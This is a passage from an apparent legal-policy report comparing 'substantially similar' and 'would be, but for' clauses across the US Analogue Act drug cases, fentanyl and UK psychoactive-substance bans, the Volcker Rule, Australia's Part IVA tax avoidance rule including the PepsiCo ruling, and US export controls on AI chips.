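The government's main reply to the charge of vagueness is that the Act punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The Supreme Court decided what that means in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Virginia with "bath salts", powders whose effects resembled those of cocaine and methamphetamine. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly sold a substance with such effects and intended people to consume it. The Court held that prosecutors must prove more, and that they can do it in either of two ways:

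- the seller knew that federal drug law controlled the substance, even without knowing which substance it was;
- the seller knew the features that make the substance an analogue, even without knowing that the law controlled it.

The Court illustrated these with ordinary drug cases. A courier who hands out white powder, knowing that it is some illegal drug, is guilty even if he cannot name it. So is a person who knows that the powder is heroin but does not know that heroin is illegal, because ignorance of the law is normally no defence.

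Chief Justice John Roberts doubted the heroin example. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. People take both recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled, and a reader who knows both names may not know that. Everyone knows that heroin is illegal, so in practice a person who knows a drug is heroin also knows it is illegal. This is much less likely for a compound first sold last year.

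McFadden had asked for a stricter knowledge requirement, partly to save the Act from vagueness. The Court answered that the statute was unambiguous, and that a knowledge requirement in any case "alleviates" vagueness, narrows the law and limits prosecutors' discretion. Several appeal courts have since treated this answer as settling the matter. Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) rely on it too in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a government filing in a later case. They also quote the Court's remark, less helpful to the government, that a stricter knowledge requirement would do nothing to cure the similarity test if that test is itself indeterminate.

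Critics dispute whether a seller can know that her product is similar to a listed drug. In *United States v. Turcotte* (2005), the Seventh Circuit wrote that analogue status is "not a fact that a defendant can know conclusively ex ante", because a jury has to find it at trial. Suppose a seller consults two chemists, and one says her product is substantially similar to a listed drug while the other says it isn't. She knows what each chemist thinks, and it is hard to say what else she could know. Yet a jury that sides with the first chemist may find that she knew the product was similar.

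This objection applies differently to the two ways of proving knowledge. A seller who believes that the law controls a product has had warning, even if the belief is only a good guess about a future verdict. Prosecutors can show such a belief through hidden stock, false labels or coded telephone calls. In *Demott*, the Chinese supplier labelled packages as metal corrosion inhibitor, and one buyer asked on the telephone for "extra tanning sessions".

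Relying on proof that the seller knew the drug's features is more troubling. In a footnote to *Demott*, the Second Circuit observed that *McFadden* seems to permit the conviction of someone who reasonably believed the product was legal, if he knew that its structure and effect were similar to those of a listed drug. The court concluded that such a knowledge requirement may not do much to reduce vagueness, but upheld the Act on other grounds. The government's reply is therefore persuasive when prosecutors prove that the defendant knew the product was controlled, but much less so when they prove only that he knew its features.

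The knowledge requirement protects some defendants. In *Demott*, the court ordered new trials for the two men who had gone to trial, partly because the jury had received the wrong instructions about knowledge. *Makkar* is a clearer example. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in a small Oklahoma town and sold a smokable incense. When questions arose about it, they offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came back. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and the trial judge did not let the jury hear about the offer.

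At the trial, the government offered no evidence that either man knew anything about the chemistry of the incense. It persuaded the judge to tell jurors that if the men knew the incense had effects similar to a controlled drug's, jurors could infer that they also knew its chemical structure was similar. Gorsuch rejected the inference. Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain, but most scientists do not put them in the same chemical group, and the government's own chemists had called the inference unsound in an earlier case. Gorsuch overturned the convictions. He thought the men's request that the police find out what was in the incense was among the most convincing evidence possible that they did not know.

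His ruling creates a difficulty for prosecutors. Most shopkeepers know what a drug does to their customers but almost nothing about its chemical structure. If prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the structure, chemists are the easiest people to convict, but they are also the most likely to know that experts disagree.

### Experts without a standard

The best evidence about how the test works in practice comes from the prosecution of Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie. Their company, Zencense, made "spice", a plant mixture containing a synthetic drug that acts somewhat like cannabis. Makers of spice originally used the compound JWH-018. The DEA announced that it would list JWH-018 from March 2011, and the industry switched to another compound before that date. When Congress was about to list that compound in July 2012, much of the industry switched again, to XLR-11. Without the Analogue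 Act, each new listing would have covered only a compound that makers were already abandoning.

The government charged Galecki and Ritchie over XLR-11, which was not then a scheduled drug, on the theory that it was an analogue of JWH-018. A jury convicted them, and each received twenty years, the mandatory minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise. That charge depended on the analogue offences. In August 2024 their lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow, asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to hold the Act void as applied to XLR-11.

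According to the petition, chemists on both sides testified that no objective standard of similarity exists. The prosecution's expert judged the two drugs similar using his own criteria, considered properties that the DEA's chemists leave out, and accepted that reasonable chemists would differ. The defence's expert, Gregory Dudley, agreed that the question was subjective but said that, whatever the phrase meant, most chemists thought XLR-11 fell outside it. A former senior DEA chemist testified that he had told the agency the same while he worked there. The petition also reports that a group of independent scientists tried to agree on a method for identifying analogues but disbanded without one. AI models that grade answers against a written specification can disagree for a similar reason, when the specification leaves them to decide how much each factor counts.

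The petition is advocacy, and several of the outside chemists it cites had written reports for another analogue prosecution. But its account of the government's own expert is still damaging. In closing, the prosecutor told jurors that they, not the chemists, were to decide the chemistry, and the judge told them that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning.

Felman and colleagues compare the jury's task to asking a mathematician whether 3 is substantially similar to 4. Mathematicians agree on how far apart 3 and 4 are, but they can't say whether that is close enough without knowing what is being counted and why. Chemists disagree both on how to measure the difference between two molecules and on how much difference is too much, whereas steel rod can be measured in millimetres.

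A Texas jury heard a related case against a retailer that had sold Zencense's products to the public, and acquitted the retailer and its owners of every analogue charge. A jury can acquit because it finds that the drug isn't similar enough, or because it finds the drug similar but doubts that the seller knew. The verdict doesn't show which happened, so the same drug may or may not have been legal in Dallas and illegal in Nevada, and this uncertainty is part of the problem for the next seller.

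In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions for the drug offences. Under the ruling, as quoted in the government's brief, two chemicals have similar structures if they share common components "to a large degree or in the main". The court then asked whether the remaining differences prevented the drug from having a similar effect. Felman and colleagues object that this treats similarity of effect as similarity of structure, the mistake Gorsuch found in *Makkar*. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than this objection suggests. In *Makkar*, the government used effect *instead of* evidence about what the sellers knew of structure. In *Galecki*, an expert testified that the two drugs shared a structural core, and the court used effect to decide whether the remaining differences mattered. However, that core is very common in medicinal chemistry, so if sharing it counts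 as similarity, the result may depend almost entirely on effect.

The Ninth Circuit also thought a rational jury could find that both men had the necessary knowledge, and it approved an instruction on deliberate ignorance, which treats a person who avoids learning a fact as knowing it. The evidence of knowledge was mixed. The day after agents searched his warehouse, Ritchie showed a DEA agent around the company's Florida premises and gave him samples and laboratory reports. The agent, who had never heard of XLR-11, told him he seemed to be taking the steps needed to stay within the law. But the company kept secret storage sites in case of seizures, and Ritchie told the same agent that he did not want to know what customers did with the product.

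Prelogar and colleagues argue that such men have little ground for complaint. They quote *Boyce Motor Lines* (1952), in which the Supreme Court said that anyone who "deliberately goes perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" takes the risk of crossing the line. Holmes's remark in the petrol tax case, which seems to contradict this, concerned a line that people could see. Under an open similarity clause they can't see it, so going close is a gamble. Holmes accepted such gambles in *Nash v. United States* (1913), writing that a man's fate often depends on his estimating some matter of degree as the jury later estimates it.

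The Supreme Court did not hear Galecki and Ritchie's case, so the Act remains in force and lower courts still use different methods to decide what is similar.

Prosecutors also find the test difficult. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, writes that they tend to avoid analogue cases, because each takes as much time as several ordinary drug cases and depends on competing expert testimony. This also affects the second half of the vagueness test, because prosecutors who have time for only a few such cases must choose among many sellers, and the Act gives them little help in choosing. According to the petition, the government also does not publish the substances it regards as analogues. A published list would not bind a jury, but a seller who ignored it could hardly claim to have had no notice.

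### Banning a class, or banning an effect

Brisson would replace the Act with bans on whole structural classes. The United States already has one such ban, covering variants of fentanyl, an opioid with medical uses that is dangerous in very small amounts. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, defining them as substances that differ from fentanyl in one or more stated ways. In this report's terms, the definition is a named-alteration clause with fentanyl as its baseline. A chemist can check a substance against the definition before anyone sells it, and a jury need not decide whether the substance is similar to fentanyl. The temporary scheduling was extended several times before Congress made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025.

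The definition is clearer but over-inclusive, because it doesn't depend on a substance's effects. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the class contains several thousand substances. Nobody knows what many of them do; some may be dangerous, some inactive and some medically useful. Mistakes can lead to long prison sentences for defendants. Federal law already set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 10 grams of a mixture containing a fentanyl analogue, compared with 40 grams for fentanyl itself, and the 2025 statute applied such minimum sentences to the class.

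Scientists object that the class also hinders research. Anyone who wants to work with a Schedule I substance needs the DEA's approval, so a chemist must go through the procedure for dangerous drugs to find out whether a substance is dangerous. If the class contains a useful medicine, perhaps even a treatment for overdoses, fewer people will look for it. Congress eased the registration rules for some researchers in the 2025 statute but did not remove the burden.

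In its 2021 review of the temporary ban, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that police encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by nearly 90 per cent between 2016–17 and 2018–19. This suggests that the class ban discouraged new variants, although China, where many of them came from, imposed its own class-wide control in May 2019. The ban did not make the opioid market safer overall, as American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly ordinary fentanyl, roughly doubled between 2017 and 2020. Nitazenes, a chemically separate family of opioids, also began to spread in the years after the ban, which is a sign of boundary shift.

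Britain dropped the comparison altogether. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the production, supply and import of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, medicines and food. This is a purpose test rather than a counterfactual clause, with no listed drug as a baseline. Changing a molecule therefore doesn't escape the ban if the new one still works as a drug. The knowledge requirement is also easier to apply than the American one. A supplier is liable if he knew, suspected or ought to have suspected that the substance was psychoactive, and a shopkeeper usually knows that much about what he sells. Possession for personal use is not an offence under the Act, except in prison, so an error in the definition mainly affects suppliers.

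A 2018 Home Office review found that the Act had largely ended open sales of new psychoactive substances in shops. More than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling them. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who said they had used one in the past year fell from 2.6 per cent in 2015–16 to 1.2 per cent in 2016–17. These figures come from a household survey, which misses prisoners and people sleeping rough, among whom synthetic cannabinoids remained common. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The Act seems to have reduced casual use but had much less effect on the heaviest users, who could buy from street dealers.

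The British definition also led to disputes about what it covered. Before the Act came into force, the government's scientific advisers concluded that the definition excluded "poppers", inhaled chemicals that briefly cause a rush, because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled in a case about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, that an indirect effect is enough, which cast doubt on the earlier advice. In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the ordinary list of controlled drugs, making it a crime to possess the gas for its effects.

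## "Would be, but for" in banking and tax law

In the steel and drug cases, officials and juries compared a product with a different product that the law already covered. Under two financial laws, they must instead compare a thing with what it would be if one fact were different. The Volcker Rule, which limits what American banks may invest in, covers funds that would be "investment companies" but for two exemptions. Australia's general rule against tax avoidance, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, depends on what would have happened if a taxpayer had not entered into a scheme. The wording is similar, but the American clause is usually easier to apply, because a lawyer can rely on the fund's papers. In a recent case under the Australian clause, judges on the country's highest court split four to three over how PepsiCo might otherwise have sold its drinks concentrate.

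### The Volcker Rule's covered funds

The Volcker Rule, which Congress enacted in 2010, generally stops banks and their affiliates from trading for their own profit and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds. To define those funds, Congress borrowed from the Investment Company Act of 1940. Under that Act, a company whose main business is investing in securities normally counts as an investment company and must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Section 3(c)(1) exempts a fund with no more than 100 investors (250 for some venture capital funds). Section 3(c)(7) exempts a fund whose investors are all "qualified purchasers", which for an individual means owning at least $5 million in investments. A fund that offers its shares to the public can use neither exemption. Hedge funds and private equity funds typically rely on one of the two.

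According to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the statute defines a hedge fund or private equity fund as an issuer that would be an investment company "but for section 3(c)(1) or 3(c)(7)", or "such similar funds as the Agencies may determine". The reference to the two exemptions is a named-alteration clause, and the five agencies that enforce the rule repeated it in their 2013 definition of a "covered fund" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The phrase about similar funds is as open-ended as the wording of the Analogue Act. But the agencies decide which funds are similar in published rules before anyone invests, whereas a drug seller has to wait for a jury to decide whether a drug is similar.

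Suppose a fund has 60 investors and holds only shares. Without the two exemptions, it would be an investment company, so it is a covered fund. Nobody has to decide how much it resembles a typical hedge fund. Its lawyers will already know which exemption it uses, because without one it would be breaking the 1940 Act. If another section of the Act also exempts the fund, it is not a covered fund, because it would not be an investment company even without the two named exemptions.

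Applying the definition means taking the fund exactly as it is and disregarding the two exemptions. It does not require working out what would have happened if Congress had never created them, in which case some of today's funds would have registered, others would have taken a different legal form, and many would not exist.

### Funds that nobody meant to restrict

The drawback is that the two exemptions depend on who the investors are and how the fund finds them, while Congress was worried about the risks that banks take. Many low-risk funds have few investors or only rich ones. The agencies knew this in 2013 and excluded several types of fund from the start, including foreign funds sold to the public, funds for public welfare and small businesses, and loan securitisations, which are pools of loans repackaged as securities.

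These exclusions turned out to be too narrow. In the Federal Register's *Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* (2020), the agencies explain that the rule had made it harder for banks to extend credit, because it restricted their dealings with funds that lend. A bank could make a loan itself but could not freely invest in a fund that made the same loan. The agencies therefore added four exclusions:

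- credit funds, which make or hold loans;
- venture capital funds, which the agencies thought did not pose the risks that Congress had in mind;
- vehicles that manage a family's wealth;
- vehicles that a bank sets up to give a customer access to a particular transaction or investment strategy.

They also loosened some of the 2013 exclusions. For example, a loan securitisation could now hold a small amount of other debt securities, as had been common in the industry before the rule.

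The Volcker Rule also caught some foreign funds by mistake. It restricts "banking entities", a term that includes companies a bank controls. The agencies had excluded covered funds from that term, but a fund organised and sold entirely abroad was often not a covered fund. If a foreign bank controlled such a fund, the fund could therefore count as a banking entity and be subject to the ban on proprietary trading. It could then face heavier compliance duties than a similar American fund that the rule was written to restrict. In July 2017 the federal banking agencies promised not to act against these funds for a year. They later extended the promise to 2021, and in 2020 all five agencies made the exemption permanent.

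Much of this record comes from the agencies' own experience and from comments by the firms they regulate. The agencies received about 40 distinct comments on the 2020 proposal. Banks and their trade groups generally supported it, while several organisations and individuals opposed it. Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group, objected that the agencies had assumed the old rule was burdensome without properly assessing the costs and benefits of changing it, which the agencies denied. Whether the rule was over-inclusive about venture capital depends partly on how much risk one thinks a bank should take. The foreign funds are clearer evidence of over-inclusion, because their treatment resulted from how two definitions interacted, not from any view about the danger they posed.

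The law firm Covington (2020) notes that each new exclusion comes with conditions. For instance, a credit fund's assets must consist solely of loans, debt instruments and related or incidental assets. A fund that holds slightly too much of something else is covered by the rule again. The changes took effect in October 2020, nearly seven years after the agencies issued the original rule. Harmless funds had a long wait, but their managers knew the rule covered them and could ask for an exclusion.

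### Part IVA and the problem of the baseline

Australia's Parliament enacted Part IVA in 1981 to replace section 260, which let courts treat a tax avoidance arrangement as void but not put anything in its place. This worked badly when the arrangement had earned money as well as sheltering it from tax, because treating the arrangement as void meant disregarding the earnings too, which left nothing to tax.

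Under Part IVA, the Commissioner of Taxation can cancel a "tax benefit", such as a deduction or an amount left out of taxable income, only if someone took part in a scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit. Judges infer the purpose from eight objective matters, including the form and substance of the scheme, not from the taxpayer's private thoughts. The purpose requirement keeps the rule from covering everyone who chooses the cheaper of two options. In *Hart* (2004), two High Court judges gave the example of a business that rents its premises instead of buying them, partly because rent is deductible, though its dominant purpose is still to have somewhere to work.

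Part IVA measures a tax benefit against what would have happened without the scheme. The official explanation of a later amendment, the Parliament of Australia's *Tax Laws Amendment (Countering Tax Avoidance and Multinational Profit Shifting) Bill 2013* (2013), describes a company that deposits $1 million for a year and earns $50,000 free of tax. If the company used a scheme to make the interest tax-free and normally pays tax at 30 per cent, the tax it avoided depends on what it would otherwise have done with the money.

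| Without the scheme, the company would have | Taxable income | Tax avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| left the money idle | $0 | $0 |
| made an ordinary deposit at the same return | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| bought shares and earned a taxable $80,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 |

The company made the same deposit and earned the same interest in all three cases. The memorandum would use the ordinary deposit as the baseline, because it involves the same sum for the same period at a comparable risk and return. Shares are too different an investment to serve as the baseline.

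Taxpayers prefer the first row. In *Spotless* (1996), companies that had put $40 million into a tax-driven investment argued that without the scheme they would have earned no interest. The High Court rejected this argument because the companies had been determined to invest the money for the short term and could reasonably have been expected to do so in Australia.

Later taxpayers had more success. In *RCI* (2011), the Full Federal Court, an appeal court, accepted that the tax on the Commissioner's alternative could be a reason to reject it, since a large enough bill would have led the parties to postpone or abandon their plans. This made the schemes that saved the most tax the easiest to defend, because it is easier to believe that nobody would have gone ahead with a deal when the normal tax on it is high. Other taxpayers argued that they would have used a different scheme that also avoided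 the tax. The High Court declined to hear the Commissioner's appeal in *RCI* in February 2012, and within three weeks the government announced that it would change the law.

### The 2013 amendment

The amendment, section 177CB, distinguishes two ways to set the baseline. One is to delete the scheme, keep everything else that happened, and apply the tax law to what remains. The memorandum gives the example of Sandy, who enters a scheme to get a large deduction in return for a doubtful right to income years later. Without the scheme there is no deduction, so the whole deduction is a tax benefit. Sandy cannot argue that he would have found another deduction, because the statute does not allow anyone to add events that never occurred.

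Deleting the scheme gives the wrong answer for the company with the deposit, because it also removes the interest. In such cases the Commissioner can reconstruct events using a reasonable alternative to the scheme. Courts must pay particular attention to the scheme's substance and its non-tax results for the taxpayer. They must ignore the tax that anyone would have paid under the alternative, so the company can no longer argue that a $15,000 tax bill would have deterred it.

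The loan in *Hart* shows why the alternative has to achieve the same things. A couple borrowed money for a family home and a rental property. They put all their repayments towards the home, so that interest built up on the rental part of the loan, where it was deductible. The Commissioner compared this with borrowing on standard terms and cancelled only the extra deductions. In its draft explanation of the amendment, the Australian Treasury (2012) points out that he would have had difficulty cancelling all the interest deductions. The couple needed to borrow, so a court might well have concluded that avoiding tax was not their dominant purpose.

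The government expected the amendment to prevent losses of over $1 billion a year. The Tax Institute, a professional body, called it an "unnecessary overreaction". In its view, the courts were already finding a tax benefit wherever a taxpayer's actions had cost the government revenue.

This objection has some merit. If the company truly would have left its money idle, the scheme cost the government nothing, yet the company owes $15,000 under the amendment. Businesses do take tax into account, so a baseline that ignores tax is a poor prediction of what they would have done. But the company did invest the money and receive $50,000, and the amended rule taxes that gain at the rate others pay on the same gain. This is easy to defend as a way of sharing the tax burden, although it means that the "reasonable alternative" is no longer quite what would have happened.

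### PepsiCo's missing royalty

The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) concerned 2009 agreements between Schweppes Australia and two American companies in the PepsiCo group, PepsiCo itself and the owner of the Gatorade brand. Schweppes got the exclusive right to bottle and sell the drinks in Australia under their brand names, and had to buy the concentrate from the group. It paid an Australian subsidiary of the group, which kept a small margin and passed the rest to an affiliate in Singapore. The agreements did not provide for a royalty for using the brands. If Schweppes had paid the American companies a royalty, they would have owed Australian tax on it.

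The Commissioner first claimed that part of the price of the concentrate was already a royalty. All seven judges rejected the resulting tax bill, because Schweppes had not paid the American companies anything. His other claim was for diverted profits tax, which Parliament added to Part IVA in 2017 for large multinationals. Its baseline test is the same, but avoiding tax need only be one of the principal purposes of the scheme. The tax is 40 per cent of the whole missing royalty, so the choice of baseline can be expensive. The dissenting judges would have upheld bills of about $18 million for two years.

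The Commissioner proposed that the parties might instead have described the payments as being for everything the PepsiCo group provided, or said expressly that the payments included a royalty. The Commissioner argued that only the wording would change, because Schweppes would have received the same things for the same money. The four judges in the majority thought this would be a "fundamentally different arrangement". Unrelated companies had agreed on the price of the concentrate, and the Commissioner accepted that it was fair. Schweppes had also given other things in return for the brands, such as its promise to build up their sales. PepsiCo had been selling concentrate to independent bottlers since the early 1900s, and the majority regarded the lack of a royalty as standard in that business. The Commissioner pointed to PepsiCo agreements in Vietnam, Thailand and Korea that did include royalties,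 but those were for water and juice, not concentrate.

The three dissenting judges did not believe the concentrate could be separated from the brands. Schweppes would not have wanted the concentrate without the right to sell Pepsi, and PepsiCo would not have sold it on those terms, so the price had to include something for the brands. In the dissenters' alternative, the American companies would have sold the concentrate themselves at the same price, which the agreements already allowed. Those companies would then have received the royalty hidden in the price and owed tax on it.

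Both sides accepted that a taxpayer has to prove that its tax bill is too high, but they disagreed about what PepsiCo had to prove to do so. The Commissioner argued that it had to identify a reasonable alternative in which it would not have owed the tax. The majority held that this is the more usual way to win, but not the only one. Under the statute, a finding of a tax benefit "must" rest on a reasonable alternative, so if there is none, there is no tax benefit. In unusual cases, a taxpayer can show that no reasonable alternative exists, and the majority thought PepsiCo had done so. Showing that the Commissioner's suggestions are unreasonable is not enough, because a court might think of a better one. The dissenters left open whether a taxpayer can win this way. They thought PepsiCo had failed in any case, because it had not ruled out the alternative in which the American companies were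 the sellers.

The majority's reading of the burden of proof seems fair. Some businesses have only one sensible way to make a deal, and on the Commissioner's view they would have to invent a second one to avoid the tax. But whether an alternative exists depends heavily on how one describes the scheme. If the absence of a royalty is part of its substance, no alternative with a royalty can match it. The dissenters warned that the diverted profits tax "could never operate" if that were so. If the absence of a royalty is only a matter of wording, almost any sale of goods together with a brand may contain a hidden royalty. Judge Goldberg faced much the same difficulty with steel rod, where the result depended on how much weight to give the one feature the producer had changed.

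Eleven judges in three courts considered whether PepsiCo owed diverted profits tax, and six of them decided that it did not. The judges disagreed less about what PepsiCo might have done than about what Schweppes had been paying for.

### What each clause requires as evidence

To apply the Volcker definition, a bank needs to know whether the fund is in the business of investing and which exemptions the fund can use. The bank can check both before it invests, because they are facts about the fund as it stands. Deleting a scheme under Part IVA is almost as simple, but first someone must decide where the scheme begins and ends. In *Hart*, if the scheme is the entire loan, deleting it removes the couple's houses as well as their extra deductions.

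Working out what would have happened requires evidence about events that never took place. The courts in PepsiCo's case heard evidence on the history of the bottling business, contracts in other countries and expert valuations of the brands. The agreements dated from 2009 and the tax bills covered 2018 and 2019, but the final ruling came only in 2025.

A taxpayer can also testify about what it would have done, and before 2013 courts could consider this testimony if other facts supported it. Such testimony is easy to give and hard to disprove, but it is less useful to taxpayers now that they cannot rely on the tax cost of the alternative.

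The taxpayer holds much of the other evidence. The trial judge in PepsiCo's case noted the lack of detailed evidence about why the group had generally used this pricing structure in 2009. The dissenters counted this against the companies, since nobody else could have supplied that evidence. This is the best reason for making the taxpayer prove its case, because a company could often win by keeping quiet if the Commissioner had to prove what it would have done.

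Parliament could avoid the reconstruction by naming the alteration in the law. For example, it could treat 10 per cent of the price of any ingredient sold together with a brand as a royalty to the brand's owner. If a bottler then paid $100 million for concentrate, the royalty would be $10 million, and no court would need to ask how else the parties might have arranged their business. But the royalty would still be $10 million if the brand was obscure and added almost nothing to the price, and the brand's owner would soon ask for an exclusion.

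## Export controls on AI chips built just below the limit

Officials who control exports of AI chips have a simpler comparison to make than the judges in PepsiCo's case, who had to work out what two companies might have agreed if they had made a different deal, because chipmakers publish how fast their products run. Even so, the United States has rewritten its limits repeatedly since 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has twice designed new ones for China that fell just below the limits then in force.

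The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, sets the limits. Its control list covers goods from machine tools to dangerous biological agents, and exporters need a licence to send listed goods to certain countries.

### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

The US government first controlled these chips through a letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, the requirement also covered future chips "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. This is an open similarity clause with a named product as its baseline. It specifies which two features to compare but not how similar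 they must be.

Six weeks later the bureau issued a general rule with numbers in it. Under the thresholds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its processing score was 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both figures are the highest values claimed in the maker's manual or brochure. Data exchange matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. The bureau would normally refuse a licence.

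The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The drafters evidently set their thresholds with that chip in mind. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so the lower data rate exempted the A800. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes the two chips as tailor-made workarounds.

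Nvidia cut the data rate of the A800 to a third below that of the A100, a large change on that measure, but left the chip unchanged on the rule's other measure. Whether this was a minimal edit depends on how much the lost speed mattered for training AI models, and the rule contained no way to weigh one measure against the other.

### Why the bureau added a second measure

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips below the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Its new rule dropped the data rate as a condition and required a licence for any chip with a processing score, now called *total processing performance*, of 4,800 or more. This covered the A800 and H800.

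Buyers could get around a limit on each chip's score by combining many smaller data-centre chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. To prevent this, the bureau added a second measure, *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Half an A100 would score 2,496, well below 4,800, but it would also have half the area, so its density would still be about 6.04 and it would still need a licence. In a summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

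The bureau also created a band below the main limits. It covered data-centre chips with a density below 5.92 that either scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the bureau before sending one to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether it could go without a licence. The burden therefore rises in steps, unlike the penalty that Levmore's motorist feared, and a company knows when its chip is in the band.

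To limit how many chips it restricted unnecessarily, the rule exempted those scoring under 4,800 that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres. Most of the exempted chips are for consumer products such as gaming computers.

Comments on the bureau's 2022 rule suggest that numbers alone do not make a rule clear. One commenter pointed out that the processing score depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and wrote a new definition. Others objected to a clause covering items "identified elsewhere" on the control list if they met or exceeded the chip thresholds. Their compliance systems assigned each product to one category, but the clause could apply to products in many. Within about a year, the bureau replaced this broad clause with a list of nine categories, much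 as Levmore's judges make broad clauses more detailed in tax cases.

### Raimondo's warning

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the company's main data-centre chips. By then, the A800 had been on sale for about eleven months. Nvidia was soon preparing another set of chips for China, including the H20.

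At a defence conference in California on 2 December, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, singled out Nvidia and said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about losing revenue. According to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, she also wanted the government to be able to tell industry its national security goal, which would have meant asking companies to follow that goal as well as the numerical limit.

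Her warning has most of the parts of a counterfactual clause. The baseline is a controlled chip, the alteration is a redesign around the limit, and the chip must still be useful for AI. But a speech does not change anyone's legal duties, so a company that sold a chip below the published limits in January 2024 broke no rule, even if it had obviously designed the chip to fit them. Under the Analogue Act, by contrast, prosecutors can charge a seller over a drug that was not listed when it was sold.

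The warning makes more sense as a statement about how quickly the government would move the limit. As with Deacero's thinner rod, a redesign pays only if the company can sell the new product long enough to recover its costs. Suppose the redesign costs $100 million and the chip then earns $50 million a month. If the government controls the chip the next day, the company loses almost all of the $100 million. If the government takes eleven months, as it did with the A800, the company earns $550 million, which is $450 million more than the redesign cost.

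The threat could deter a company that believed it, but Nvidia had little reason to believe it. In March 2024 Raimondo said that her department looked at the chip controls "every single day", according to Fortune (2024). The H20 went on sale that year, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, sixteen months after her threat and under a different president.

### Three ways to cover what the numbers miss

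Much of the software and many of the parts on the control list are controlled only if they are "specially designed" for something. The 2022 rule, for instance, covers software specially designed for developing or producing a controlled chip. The export regulations define the phrase in two steps. The first step covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, as well as parts for use in a controlled product. The second step releases some of these items from the definition, including any part that has the same function and performance as a part of an uncontrolled product already in production, and differs in form only so that it will fit.

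Unusually, that release is a named-alteration clause that works in the exporter's favour. Its baseline is an uncontrolled part, and a change of form made only for fit doesn't count. The exporter is the first to apply the whole definition, before shipping, and can ask the bureau for a ruling if the answer is unclear. So the exporter knows the full test in advance, but not how an official might apply it. One commenter asked the bureau to replace "specially designed" with technical limits, citing a principle that a Cold War export committee had adopted in 1951. The bureau replied that it needed the phrase to define the scope of the controls, and that the committee had been defunct since 1994.

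However, the definition is little help against a chip like the A800, because it concerns the properties that bring an item up to the controlled level, and the A800 stayed below that level.

*End-use controls* instead apply a purpose test, which needs no comparison with a listed chip. Under these catch-all rules, an exporter may need a licence for goods below the listed thresholds if it knows that they are going to a prohibited use, such as a supercomputer in China. The exporter again decides first, one sale at a time. The published rule and a list of "red flags", warning signs that call for further checks, give it notice. The bureau added five red flags in 2023. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, much as the jury could in Galecki and Ritchie's trial.

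The weakness of these controls is that sellers often don't know how their goods will be used. In 2022 the bureau said that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it harder to tell which goods were for a restricted use. It therefore announced that Americans needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even when they could not determine what the chips were for.

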